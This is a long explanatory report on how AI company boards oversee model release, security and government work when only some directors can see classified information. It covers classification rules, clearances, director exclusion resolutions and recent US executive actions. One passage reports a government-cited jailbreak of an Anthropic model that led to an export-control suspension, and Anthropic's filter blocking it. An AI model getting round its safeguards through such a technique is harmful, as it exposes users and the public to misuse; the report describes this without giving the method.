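# Board oversight of AI safety when some directors hold classified information

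## What a board decides about AI safety, and how classified information works

A company's board of directors is responsible for the company as a whole. The board appoints the chief executive and approves the company's largest decisions, and shareholders can sue directors for neglecting either task. At companies that build the most capable AI models, those decisions include whether a model is safe enough to release. In the United States, part of the evidence for that decision is now secret. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, June 2026), directed agencies to assess the cyber capabilities of AI models through a classified benchmarking process.

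Suppose a board of nine directors must vote on whether to release a new AI model. Management has tested the model and recommends release. Three of the directors have also attended a government briefing on what the model could do to computer networks, and they may not share any of it with the other six. One of the three proposes delaying the release by a month, but when the chair asks why, she says she cannot give her reasons. The other six must decide how much weight to give her request, and all nine will be accountable for the result.

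### What reaches the board

Management, meaning the chief executive and the staff below, runs the company. It trains and tests the models and writes the recommendation to the board. The board decides how much management may do on its own authority and approves or refuses anything beyond that. Most outside directors are part-time, and most of what they know about a model comes from management.

A board committee is a group of directors assigned a subject, such as the accounts or executive pay. Some committees only study a matter and make recommendations, while others can act on the board's behalf. OpenAI's safety committee has moved from the first kind towards the second. When the board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, OpenAI (2024) said it would make recommendations to the full board, beginning with a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. Four directors, including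 the chief executive, Sam Altman, led the committee, and five senior technical staff also sat on it. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a major release until its safety concerns were met, while a separate Safety Advisory Group of staff assessed risks and safeguards and advised management. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company, has cast doubt on how firm the committee's power to delay releases is, writing that it "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, up to halting a release.

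Directors tend to face five kinds of safety decision. The most regular is whether to release a model outside the company, delay it or restrict it. Security spending gets less attention, but someone has to decide which attackers the company will pay to keep out, and stopping a foreign intelligence service costs far more than stopping an ordinary thief. Directors may also approve the safety framework, a document that sets out which risks the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's public statement under both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

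Pauses are rarer and more expensive. A board may have to stop a training run or withdraw a model that customers already use, and the pressure to do so can come from outside the company. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The last kind of decision is about government work, namely whether to sell to military and intelligence agencies and whether to let them test models before release. According to the same briefing, companies that agree to such testing can expect closer security collaboration and more probing questions about how they built the model.

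Classified information can affect any of these decisions. An intelligence report on who is trying to steal the company's models is as relevant to the security budget as a classified test result is to the decision to release a model.

Directors are chosen in different ways and judge by different standards. At Anthropic, both the stockholders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elect directors. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. None of this entitles a director to receive classified information. The government decides who may receive it, under rules it designed for its own officials and contractors.

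### Levels, compartments and who may classify

Classified information is information that the government has formally marked as secret at a stated level and that only authorised people may see. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, governs it. Its text is on the White House's *21st Century Government* page. The Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives office that supervises the system, describes the order as the most recent on classification in its *Frequently Asked Questions- E.O. 13526 and 32 CFR Part 2001*.

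The order has three levels, which differ by the harm that an unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause:

- Confidential: damage to national security.
- Secret: serious damage.
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage.

The classifying official must be able to identify or describe that damage. Information stays unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, and it is classified at the lower level if there is significant doubt about which level applies.

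Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other government officials with a written delegation may classify information in the first place. A company cannot classify its own test results, however dangerous it believes them to be. If a contractor's employee produces something that seems to need classification, the employee must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Company staff can and must carry an existing classification forward. A summary or paraphrase of a secret document is also secret, so a director's handwritten note of a briefing has the same classification level as what the briefer said.

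The White House order also bars officials from classifying information to conceal a breach of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. This gives a cleared director grounds to challenge a marking, but not to ignore it. If the official cannot set an earlier date for declassification, the information stays classified for ten years, or for up to 25 if it is sensitive enough. Many of the directors who vote on a model this year will therefore have left the board before they could learn what their cleared colleagues knew.

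Some information has extra access rules on top of its classification level, and these restricted groupings are called compartments. Sensitive compartmented information concerns or derives from intelligence sources, methods or analysis, and the Director of National Intelligence sets the controls on it. A special access programme limits who can see information about a particular subject. Only a few of the most senior officials can create one, normally after finding that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the usual rules for its level are too weak. They must keep the number of people with access reasonably small. Nuclear weapons data falls under a separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which has its own categories. Two directors who both hold Top Secret clearances may therefore still be unable to discuss a given programme with each other, because only one of them has access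 to it.

### Clearance, need to know and access

Under the order, a person may see a piece of classified information only if an agency has found the person eligible, the person has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the person has a need to know that particular information. A security clearance is the finding of eligibility, so it does not give access by itself. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the government's rulebook for contractors, defines access as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the government must also find a contractor eligible before the company or its employees can get access.

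Of the conditions for access to classified information, need to know fits a director's role worst. Under Executive Order 13526, an official must determine that the recipient requires the information to perform or assist in a lawful and authorised governmental function. Under the contractor rulebook, an authorised holder of the information may make the determination, but the recipient must need it to fulfil a classified contract or programme. Both definitions depend on a task set by the government, whereas a director's task, overseeing the business for its owners, comes from company law. The two may overlap, for example where an agency wants the board to understand a threat before approving a budget, but a director who needs information only to do the job of a director has not yet met either definition. A company also cannot clear its whole board as a precaution, because the order requires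 agencies to establish that a person needs access before they start the clearance procedure.

A retired general may remain eligible for access to classified information after losing the access itself. Paul Nakasone, who had led the National Security Agency until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee that June. Suppose that another general, with a Top Secret clearance, retires and takes a similar seat. His eligibility may outlast his service for a while, or an agency may renew it without much work. But he loses his access, because it depended on duties he no longer performs, and he cannot take classified papers with him. If the government now holds a secret assessment of his new company's model, he has no more right to see it than a director who has never held a clearance, though he would probably get through the paperwork faster.

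The only exception for people like him is a waiver of the need-to-know requirement. An agency may grant it to someone who once held a senior policy-making post by presidential appointment, if it determines in writing that doing so is consistent with national security. The waiver covers only items that the person originated, reviewed, signed or received while in that post, so a former official could reread an old memorandum but could not see a test result from 2026.

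For these reasons, a "cleared director" is one who has both clearance and access for the information involved in a particular matter. The same person can be cleared for one matter but not another.

### The nondisclosure agreement and the penalties

The usual nondisclosure agreement is a short government form, the SF 312. The *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* reproduces it with the statutes behind it and a set of questions and answers. The signer promises the United States, not the company, never to pass classified information to anyone without first verifying that the government has authorised that person to receive it. The promise covers information the signer hears as well as reads. It has no end date, so it still applies after the clearance, the directorship and the job end, unless the government releases the signer in writing. The chair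 and the other directors cannot waive it, even by a unanimous vote.

The criminal law behind the form is patchy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) states that there is "no blanket prohibition" on unauthorised disclosure. Instead, several statutes cover particular kinds of information or particular situations. The broadest is the Espionage Act, which covers national defence information and does not mention classified information. Unlawfully communicating national defence information, with the relevant intent or state of mind, carries up to ten years in prison. The Act also covers unlawful receipt and retention, so the person who is told the information may be liable too. Disclosing classified information about codes and communications intelligence carries the same ten-year maximum. Passing secrets to a foreign government's agent can bring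 a life sentence and, in certain circumstances, death.

The prosecutions that the Congressional Research Service cites involve spying and leaks to the public. One contractor, for example, received 63 months in prison for giving a document to a news outlet. None of the cases involves a director who confided in a colleague before a vote, so it is somewhat uncertain how a prosecutor would treat such a case. A director would be unwise to rely on that uncertainty. An agency can impose lesser sanctions without a trial. It can withdraw access even for a negligent breach, and a director who loses access can no longer do the work for which the board wanted a cleared director. The government can also enforce the agreement as a contract. The Supreme Court let it take a former CIA employee's profits from a book that he had not submitted for review.

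### Trade secrets, legal advice and unpublished government papers

Companies mark many documents "confidential", but nearly all of these have nothing to do with the lowest level of government classification, which is also called "Confidential". A trade secret, such as a training method, is valuable because competitors do not have it. It belongs to the company, which can show it to any director. The law punishes people who steal trade secrets, but a chief executive who explains one to the board commits no offence. Legally privileged advice is a lawyer's confidential advice that a court will not normally force the client to reveal. Here the client is the company, so its directors can ordinarily see the advice without affecting that protection, but the company could lose it by showing the advice to outsiders.

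Unpublished government documents are the easiest to mistake for classified ones. An agency may send a company a draft test method or a warning about an attack and limit who may read it. Much of this is controlled unclassified information, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to handle under special controls. The definition excludes classified information. The company may still have to follow the limits, which come from the rule or contract behind the marking. The board can read that rule or contract and ask the agency to add the remaining directors to the list of permitted readers. Export-control law is harder to deal with because it can make it a crime to give certain technical data to a director who is a foreign national.

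With that exception, criminal law keeps only classified information from an uncleared director, and only as far as the statutes reach. Any restriction on other information comes from a decision that the company or an agency can change, and directors can assert their legal rights to information against management. In the case of the nine directors, the company's own test report on the model may well be in the same folder as notes from the secret briefing. If the report contains nothing classified, the six uncleared directors are entitled to argue for access to all of it.

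### Four ways in which directors might be equals

Boards like to describe themselves as bodies of equals, and the phrase can mean at least four things.

Equal votes means that each director's vote counts the same. Delaware law, under which many large American companies are incorporated, applies this rule unless the company's charter sets a different one, and the rules on classified information don't change that. Equal information means that all the directors have the same facts when they vote. The nine directors no longer have equal information as soon as three of them leave for the briefing.

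Equal power to question is harder to see and probably matters more. It means that any director can ask management or a colleague a question, get an answer, and test it. An uncleared director can ask anything, but no one may answer her about the classified material, and she may not know enough to ask the right question. Cleared directors also lose some of their ability to test answers. The one who wants a month's delay cannot check her reading of the briefing with her own lawyer, or with the best engineer on the board if he is one of the six uncleared directors.

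Equal accountability means that all the directors answer for the decision in the same way, to shareholders, regulators and courts. Company law determines whether a judge would expect as much of the six directors without the classified information as of the three who have it, but the public will not distinguish between them.

Voting power and access to information don't always go together on a board. Paul Christiano, who has evaluated frontier models for the US government, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit above the company, and sits on the company's own board as a non-voting observer. An observer can know everything the directors know but has no vote, while a director without a clearance has a vote but can't see the classified information.

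Directors have never had equal information, and this should lower the standard for judging a partly cleared board. The former banker understands the accounts best, the engineer understands the model, and the others trust them. But a director who doubts the banker can read the accounts, ask for a second explanation or have the board hire an accountant. Most directors seldom do so, yet the banker knows they could and prepares accordingly. The six directors without clearance have no such check on a classified point, however diligent they are. If they defer to the cleared director who wants a delay, three people have in effect decided for nine. If they outvote her because she gave no reasons, the briefing has had no effect on the decision, and she shares responsibility for a release that she had grounds to oppose but could not argue against.

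## Finding out which AI safety information is classified

A board cannot sensibly decide which directors to clear until it knows what sensitive information the company holds. The general counsel and the head of security can usually list this information together. Most of it comes from five sources: government tests of a model's cyber capability, intelligence briefings about theft, classified contracts, tests related to weapons, and government orders that limit whom the company may tell. Some of it is unclassified information that an agency has chosen to keep private. A company that treats all of it as classified will withhold more from its uncleared directors than the law requires.

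### Government tests of cyber capability

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Section 3 of the order, as posted by the White House, gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and other officials.

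The agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". That wording does not entitle developers to see them, and the order's closing provisions rule out any right that a company could enforce in court. A developer could therefore learn that its model is covered without learning why. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, so management may be unable to tell the board in spring whether an autumn release will fall under the process.

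The order describes the benchmarking process as classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold is classified too. Neither source makes clear whether the result, the NSA director's finding that a given model is covered, is also classified. The company should first ask the NSA this in writing. If the result is not classified, every director could be told whether the model they are voting on is covered, which is important to know even without a score or a reason.

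Probably only a few cleared researchers and security staff will receive an assessment. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise developers to work out what personnel and processes they need for classified evaluations, including clearances. The assessment is directly relevant to the release decision, but uncleared directors may not be told the test tasks, the scores or the threshold. Unless the agency objects, they can be told that the company submitted the model and when the government had access to it.

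Directors without clearance can also see the company's own cyber tests, which Levi and colleagues recommend starting now. These tests stay unclassified only if staff build them without classified material. If a cleared researcher rewrites a test after seeing the government's version, the new results may become classified too, so it is safer to finalize the tests before anyone attends a briefing. Directors may rely more on these tests in future because the government may be publishing less evidence. A senator's letter of June 26 (U.S. Senate, 2026) cited reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

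A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", the outside organisations that receive it early. The public release may come later. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance, so the company still has the legal authority to decide on release.

### The unpublished framework and the lawsuit over it

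The terms of that access are in a voluntary framework that the White House says it finished on August 1, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, is suing to obtain the text, which the White House has not published. A White House official effectively confirmed to Axios that the framework is unclassified but said this did not oblige the administration to "broadcast" it.

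Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. Fortune (2026) reported that on August 4 officials went through the text with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Fortune called the text the current draft, although the White House had already described it as complete. The meetings were at staff level, so the people in a company who know the framework best may be policy staff the directors have never met.

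Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the framework's contents, relying on people briefed on the meetings. By that account, the framework applies to closed models, which the public cannot download, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. This may not be the same test as the one in the executive order, which depends on cyber capability and the NSA director's finding. A board should ask management which test the government applied to the company's model.

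During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees" would have limited access. Axios does not make clear whose employees these are, but a court brief, Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), takes them to be the company's own. If that is right, the engineers who would normally answer a director's questions could lose much of their access to the model in the weeks before the vote. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, so the review would come when a delay is most costly.

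According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the framework was also expected to set confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. These requirements may limit what a board can read, though the company can ask the agency to relax them if the framework is unclassified.

On August 7 Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request with four government offices for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the framework. It sued the offices on September 1. Its lawyers argued that the executive order classifies only the benchmarking methodology and does not provide for secrecy about the 30-day access period or the choice of trusted partners. This is one side's brief, though the order's wording supports it. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that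 the first release of records ran to 132 pages, nearly all redacted. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

A director of a participating company is in a better position than the plaintiffs to learn what the framework says, because her colleagues have seen it and no publicly disclosed classification rule stops them from describing it to her.

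### Briefings on espionage and theft

Intelligence and law enforcement agencies may warn a company that a foreign service is trying to steal its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. The head of security would most likely hear this warning, perhaps with the chief executive. Very little is public about what AI companies have heard in such briefings, so a board has to plan for them mostly from general classification rules.

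A warning of this kind affects decisions about the security budget, which data centres may hold the weights and how thoroughly the company vets its staff. Suppose an agency briefs the head of security on how intruders broke into a similar company, and she then asks the board for $40 million to replace a type of network equipment. She can explain what the equipment does and why it is weak if she could have known this without the briefing. If the agency agrees, she can add that a government warning influenced the request, but she cannot say which foreign service was responsible or how the government found out. The directors can judge whether replacing the equipment is worth $40 million as protection against an ordinary attacker, but they cannot judge how likely an attack like the one in the briefing is unless the agency approves an unclassified summary.

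Companies also send threat information to the government. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to share its threat intelligence reports with government partners before publishing them and to take part in the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that Executive Order 14409 created. The whole board can ordinarily see what the company itself wrote, but an agency's reply may be classified, so staff should file the two separately.

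### Classified contracts

A company that does classified work for the military or an intelligence agency needs a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that the company as an organisation may hold classified information. Classified information that arrives through contracts is the easiest to inventory because contracts come with paperwork. For defence work, the customer fills in a contract security classification specification, Form DD 254, which sets out the level of access the work requires and the applicable guidance. The form is usually unclassified, so the general counsel can often show it to the whole board.

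Classified material under the contract goes to the engineers who do the work and to the facility security officer, the employee who runs the company's security programme. The senior management official, the cleared person accountable to the government for these operations, may see it too. The board decides whether to take the work, which uses of the model to permit and whether to change its safeguards for the customer. Directors can normally discuss these decisions and the price unless the contract's existence is classified.

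For example, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its model Claude took place largely in public. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, reported that the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. A board could weigh the principle at stake against the lost business without seeing classified information.

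The model's behavior is harder to oversee once the customer has installed it. If the model fails on a classified network, the engineers who see the failure may be unable to describe it to the colleagues training the next version, or to the uncleared directors who will vote on releasing that version. Before signing the contract, the company should ask the customer who decides what information about a failure can leave the network, and how quickly.

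### Nuclear and other weapons tests

Developers also test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon. Under the Atomic Energy Act, data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, unless the government has removed it from that category. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because no official has to classify it, as is normally required. Read literally, the Act could cover a paragraph that a model writes for a tester at a private company.

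Courts have not settled whether the rule can be enforced that far, and a company would be unwise to risk a lawsuit to test it. In 1979 the government obtained a preliminary injunction to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper had printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

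It is safer for the government to do the most sensitive testing. Anthropic has worked this way with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear stockpile. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that the agency had given it a list of nuclear risk indicators, written at a classification level that Anthropic's technical staff could see. The staff used the list, without needing the secrets behind it, to build a filter that separates worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones.

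Only employees with the right clearance can see the detailed results of a classified test of an AI model for nuclear risks, and the Energy Department has its own clearances, called Q and L. The results are relevant to the model's safeguards and the decision to release it. If the agency agrees, the whole board can hear that the test took place, whether the testers asked for changes and whether the company made them.

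Biology and chemistry have no born-secret rule. A company's own test of whether its model gives useful advice about a pathogen normally starts out unclassified, so directors can see the results. A government laboratory's test of the same model may be classified from the start.

### Orders that limit whom the company may tell

Some government orders require a company to keep them secret whether or not their contents are classified. The FBI can use a national security letter to demand certain customer records without a judge's approval, and can forbid the company to reveal that it received one. The company may still tell the people it needs in order to comply, a lawyer who advises on the letter, and anyone else the FBI permits. Directors are not automatically included. Orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs surveillance for intelligence purposes, are usually classified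 and require the company to keep them secret.

Yahoo carried out one such order without involving its security chief. Reuters reported in October 2016 that Yahoo had secretly built software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming email for information that US intelligence officials wanted. According to Reuters's sources, who included former employees, the chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and the general counsel, Ron Bell, had email engineers write the program without involving the security team. The security team found it within weeks and at first thought that hackers had broken in. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer, left the company. He told his staff that the decision had harmed users' security, because a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored messages.

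The *New York Times* soon published a narrower account. Its sources said that a secret court order had required Yahoo to look for a digital signature linked to a state-sponsored terrorist group, and that the company had adapted an existing filter that caught spam and child abuse images. Yahoo called the Reuters article misleading and denied that the scanning it described existed on its systems.

At least one Yahoo director knew about the order, because Mayer sat on the board. There is no public record of whether the others knew. An independent board committee later investigated the 2014 theft of user data and concluded that the full board had not received adequate information about how serious it was. No court order explains that failure, so it is only weak evidence about the email program, but it is a reason not to assume that the directors heard everything their security staff knew.

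It is also unclear whether the order required Mayer and Bell to leave Stamos out or whether they chose to. Directors can prepare for this without knowing of any order. They can instruct the general counsel to ask the government for permission to tell the head of security and at least one outside director about any secret order that would change a product.

### The June 2026 action against Anthropic

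The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic on June 12, 2026 was far less secret. The company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern barring all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Protect Democracy says the company had ninety minutes to comply, which is too little time for most boards to convene.

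The department used an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential written notice (in the ordinary sense, not the classification level) that a specific company now needs a licence to export something. Anthropic described the letter publicly the same day, and Bloomberg published it on June 16. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries including Russia and China, but did not identify which military-intelligence uses the models had made possible.

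Management also had little information at first. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a report that it believed had led to the directive, and it described the flaws exposed by the technique as minor and already known.

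David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side publicly. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both versions. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said that Anthropic refused and that export controls were the last resort. Anthropic's statement that day did not mention any such request, so a director who had read only that statement would not have known to ask management about it.

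By June 30, when the department lifted the controls, Anthropic had reviewed the evidence with the government. *Redeploying Fable 5* identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. It also disclosed that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic said that every other model it tested could do the same, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

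Most of the technical reasoning that became public therefore came from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the flaw look small. No classified finding appears in these accounts, though one may exist. The main evidence was a private company's report, and once Anthropic had it, Anthropic had no apparent reason under classification rules to keep it from any director. It is unclear from the accounts whether the directors saw it. A director who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident could have read the report, but the directive would have barred them from trying the models.

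The openness also let outsiders test the government's claim. Roytburg reported that Stamos, by then a former security chief of both Yahoo and Facebook, organised a letter in which dozens of security executives called the capability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. An uncleared director could ask management to respond to that letter, which would be impossible with a classified test. In August, a U.S. Senate (2026) letter requested an unclassified explanation of the administration's policy on limiting access to models, with a classified annex if necessary. A company can ask an agency for its reasons in the same form.

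### A sample inventory

For each item, the inventory should record what kind of restriction applies, who can confirm it, who in the company has the item and what the other directors may hear. The inventory itself must be unclassified if the whole board is to use it. However, the existence of a contract or briefing can be secret, and a list of individually harmless facts can become classified if together they reveal something new. The facility security officer should therefore check the draft with the agencies concerned before it circulates.

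The general counsel keeps orders with a duty of silence separately, since listing one in the inventory could breach that duty. The board's version includes the same line about such orders whether or not the company has received any. The table shows how the inventory might look at Halden AI, an invented developer preparing to release a model called H4.

| Item | Restriction, and who can confirm it | Who has it | Decision it affects | What the whole board may hear |
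|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government cyber assessment of H4 | Classified; NSA | Two cleared researchers | Release of H4 | Dates of government access; whether H4 is covered, if the NSA confirms that this is unclassified |
| Framework for government access | Unclassified, with nondisclosure terms; Office of the National Cyber Director | Head of policy, general counsel | Release date | The full text, if the terms allow; otherwise ask for permission |
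| Halden's own cyber tests | Company confidential; general counsel | Testing team | Release of H4 | Everything |
| Briefing on attempted theft of weights | Secret; FBI | Head of security, one cleared director | Security budget | The spending request and any approved unclassified summary |
| Model on a military network | Secret; the customer, through Form DD 254 | Cleared engineers, senior management official | Permitted uses and safeguards | Price, length and permitted uses; failures only as the customer approves |
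| Nuclear test of H4 | Restricted Data; Energy Department | Two employees with Q clearances | Safeguards, release of H4 | That the test took place and what Halden changed, if the department agrees |
| Export control letter | Unclassified, sent in confidence; Commerce Department | Chief executive, general counsel | Withdrawal of a model | Normally the whole letter, once counsel has checked its terms |
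| Orders with a duty of silence (standing line) | Depends on the order; general counsel | Not stated | Product security, user privacy | The procedure for handling such orders, and numbers only in the broad ranges that the law lets companies publish |

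## Deciding which directors are cleared and which are excluded

A board has less freedom in deciding which directors may see classified information than in most of its own affairs. A company that wants to hold such information must give a government agency a list of the people who control the company, and the agency decides which of them need a clearance and which the company may exclude.

This procedure comes with a facility clearance, which a company cannot apply for by itself. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a government customer or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company for work that requires access to classified information. A developer without a classified contract might still receive secrets, because the same rules do not stop agencies from giving access under other authorities to individuals they choose. The NSA could in principle brief a single director about the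 company's model. The agency would choose which director to brief, and the board might have no say.

### Key management personnel

Section 117.7 of the contractor rulebook (eCFR, *§ 117.7 Procedures*) starts with three security posts: the senior management official, who answers to the government for classified work; the facility security officer; and an insider threat official, who looks for employees who might leak or steal. All three must hold clearances at the same level as the company's and, barring exceptional circumstances, be US citizens. One employee may fill more than one post.

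The company then lists its majority owners and any other official who can directly or indirectly influence its management or its classified contracts. Directors fit that description because they appoint the chief executive and approve the budget. The agency in charge, usually the Defense Department, has to agree to the list. It can require each of these people to obtain a clearance or let the company formally exclude them.

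Section 117.7 does not require a clearance for any particular director, but the Defense Department has required one for the chair in the past. The Defense Security Service's *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2018), written by the office that then handled facility clearances, lists the chair of every corporation among those who need a clearance, along with any vice chair who might stand in. The handbook predates the current 2021 rule, so a company should ask whether its agency still expects this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 95.18 Key personnel* (1997), a parallel rule for the nuclear industry, lists only the senior management official and the facility security officer as people who must always be cleared. An AI company may want a cleared chair in any case, because the chair runs the meetings where cleared and uncleared directors argue.

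The company needs to review the list whenever the board changes. It must report each new director and state whether that person holds a clearance, is excluded, or is temporarily excluded while a clearance application is pending.

### What the board promises when it excludes a director

An exclusion resolution is a formal board decision, and the agency receives a copy. The board uses the rule's wording to affirm that the named director "will not require, will not have, and can be effectively and formally excluded" from all classified information disclosed to the company. Another version excludes the director only from Secret or only from Top Secret information, so a director with a Secret clearance may still have to leave the room for Top Secret matters.

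The board must also affirm that the director "does not occupy a position that would enable them to adversely affect" the company's policies or practices in performing classified contracts. Read literally, this condition would rule out almost every director. The board of an AI developer may decide which military uses of a model to permit, which safeguards to keep and whether to take government work at all. Each of these decisions can change how the company performs a classified contract, and the customer may well consider the change adverse.

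The government cannot be applying the condition that literally, because the Defense Security Service published a model resolution for excluding directors by name. In that version the excluded directors "shall not affect adversely corporate/company policies or practices", which is a promise about their behaviour. The current wording describes what their position allows them to do, as the nuclear rule already did in 1997, so directors cannot meet the condition by behaving well. The wording for temporary exclusions omits the condition.

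On a more workable reading, the position alone does not enable one director among nine to do harm, because that director cannot give orders to staff and can be outvoted. This argument weakens as more directors are excluded. If six of the nine are excluded, they can outvote the cleared directors on anything, including funding for a secure building. The board can reduce the problem by delegating the performance of classified contracts to a cleared committee and retaining control of policies that apply to every customer.

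Suppose the excluded directors want to stop customers from using the company's model to choose military targets. Arguing on public grounds for a ban in the published usage policy is ordinary board business. But if they tell engineers to change the settings of one classified system, they are doing what the resolution said they were not in a position to do. Many cases will fall between these two, and section 117.7 contains no test for them. It directs contractors to send questions of interpretation to their agency, and the general counsel should do so before a contested vote.

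The words "will not require" are also awkward, because the board tells the government that six directors do not need classified information and may later ask them to vote on a model when a classified test is the best evidence about it. The statement is probably accurate in the rule's sense, since those directors do not need the information to carry out a classified contract, but a shareholder who reads it during a lawsuit may take it differently. The board can record in its minutes that it was affirming the directors' lack of access, not finding the information irrelevant to their votes.

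Some corporate groups put their classified work in a subsidiary with its own cleared board and exclude the parent company as a whole. Under the Defense Security Service's model resolution, the parent gives the subsidiary "full authority to act completely independent of" it on classified contracts. This arrangement suits an AI developer much less well than it may suit a conglomerate with unrelated military and consumer products, because the developer's subsidiary would be selling the military a version of the same model that the parent sells to everyone else. The subsidiary's directors could learn of a dangerous flaw in that model while the parent's directors decide on the public release without knowing about it.

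### Supervising the senior management official

The senior management official is typically the chief executive or the majority owner, according to Blank Rome's *NISPOM Creates New Requirements for Senior Management Officials*. Until 2021, this person could delegate responsibility for the security programme to another employee, but the current rule no longer allows this. The law firm reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency has signalled that it will hold these officials to their duties.

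The official appoints the other two security officials in writing and must "remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations". The official must base decisions on classified threat reporting and a thorough understanding of the effects of losing classified information. The official cannot delegate accountability to a subordinate manager.

A board normally supervises a chief executive by asking for reasons, but the rule requires the chief executive to act on reports that an uncleared board cannot read. If he closes a research office abroad and cites a classified threat, the directors cannot tell whether he judged the threat sensibly, exaggerated it, or used it as a pretext for closing an office he never liked. They are even less likely to notice if he hardly reads the reports and so never brings the board a proposal.

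The chief executive still answers to the board, which sets the budget and can dismiss him. But dismissal becomes more complicated, because a company needs a cleared senior management official to keep its facility clearance. The Code of Federal Regulations allows a new official to start work while temporarily excluded, as long as a sufficiently cleared employee can perform the security duties in the meantime. The board should therefore make sure that at least one other senior person holds the right clearance, so that the chief executive's clearance doesn't become a reason to keep him.

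Under section 117.7, the senior management official must certify in writing each year that the company has inspected its own security programme and that the other key management personnel have been briefed on the results. Excluded directors remain on the list of key management personnel, so on its face this requirement covers them, and they should receive an unclassified briefing. They will learn from it whether the company protects classified information properly, but not whether a classified report on a model should worry them.

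### SpaceX and Elon Musk's clearance

SpaceX has been both a classified contractor and a frontier AI developer since February 2026, when it acquired xAI, which makes the Grok models. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) reported that the company flew 11 of the 12 medium- and heavy-lift missions in the main national security launch programme in 2025. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its share offering, federal agencies accounted for about a fifth of its revenue in 2025. Elon Musk is the company's chief executive, chief technical officer and chair.

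In December 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Musk lacked access to some of SpaceX's most secret work. The company's lawyers had advised senior executives not to seek a higher clearance for him, because he would have had to answer questions about drug use and his contacts with foreign nationals, according to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *Why Elon Musk Doesn’t Have Top Security Clearance* (2024). Musk already had a Top Secret clearance, and he might have lost it by applying for a higher one, according to Dodds in *Elon Musk’s drug use and Putin ties has stopped SpaceX*. Futurism reported that about 400 SpaceX staff had the higher permissions.

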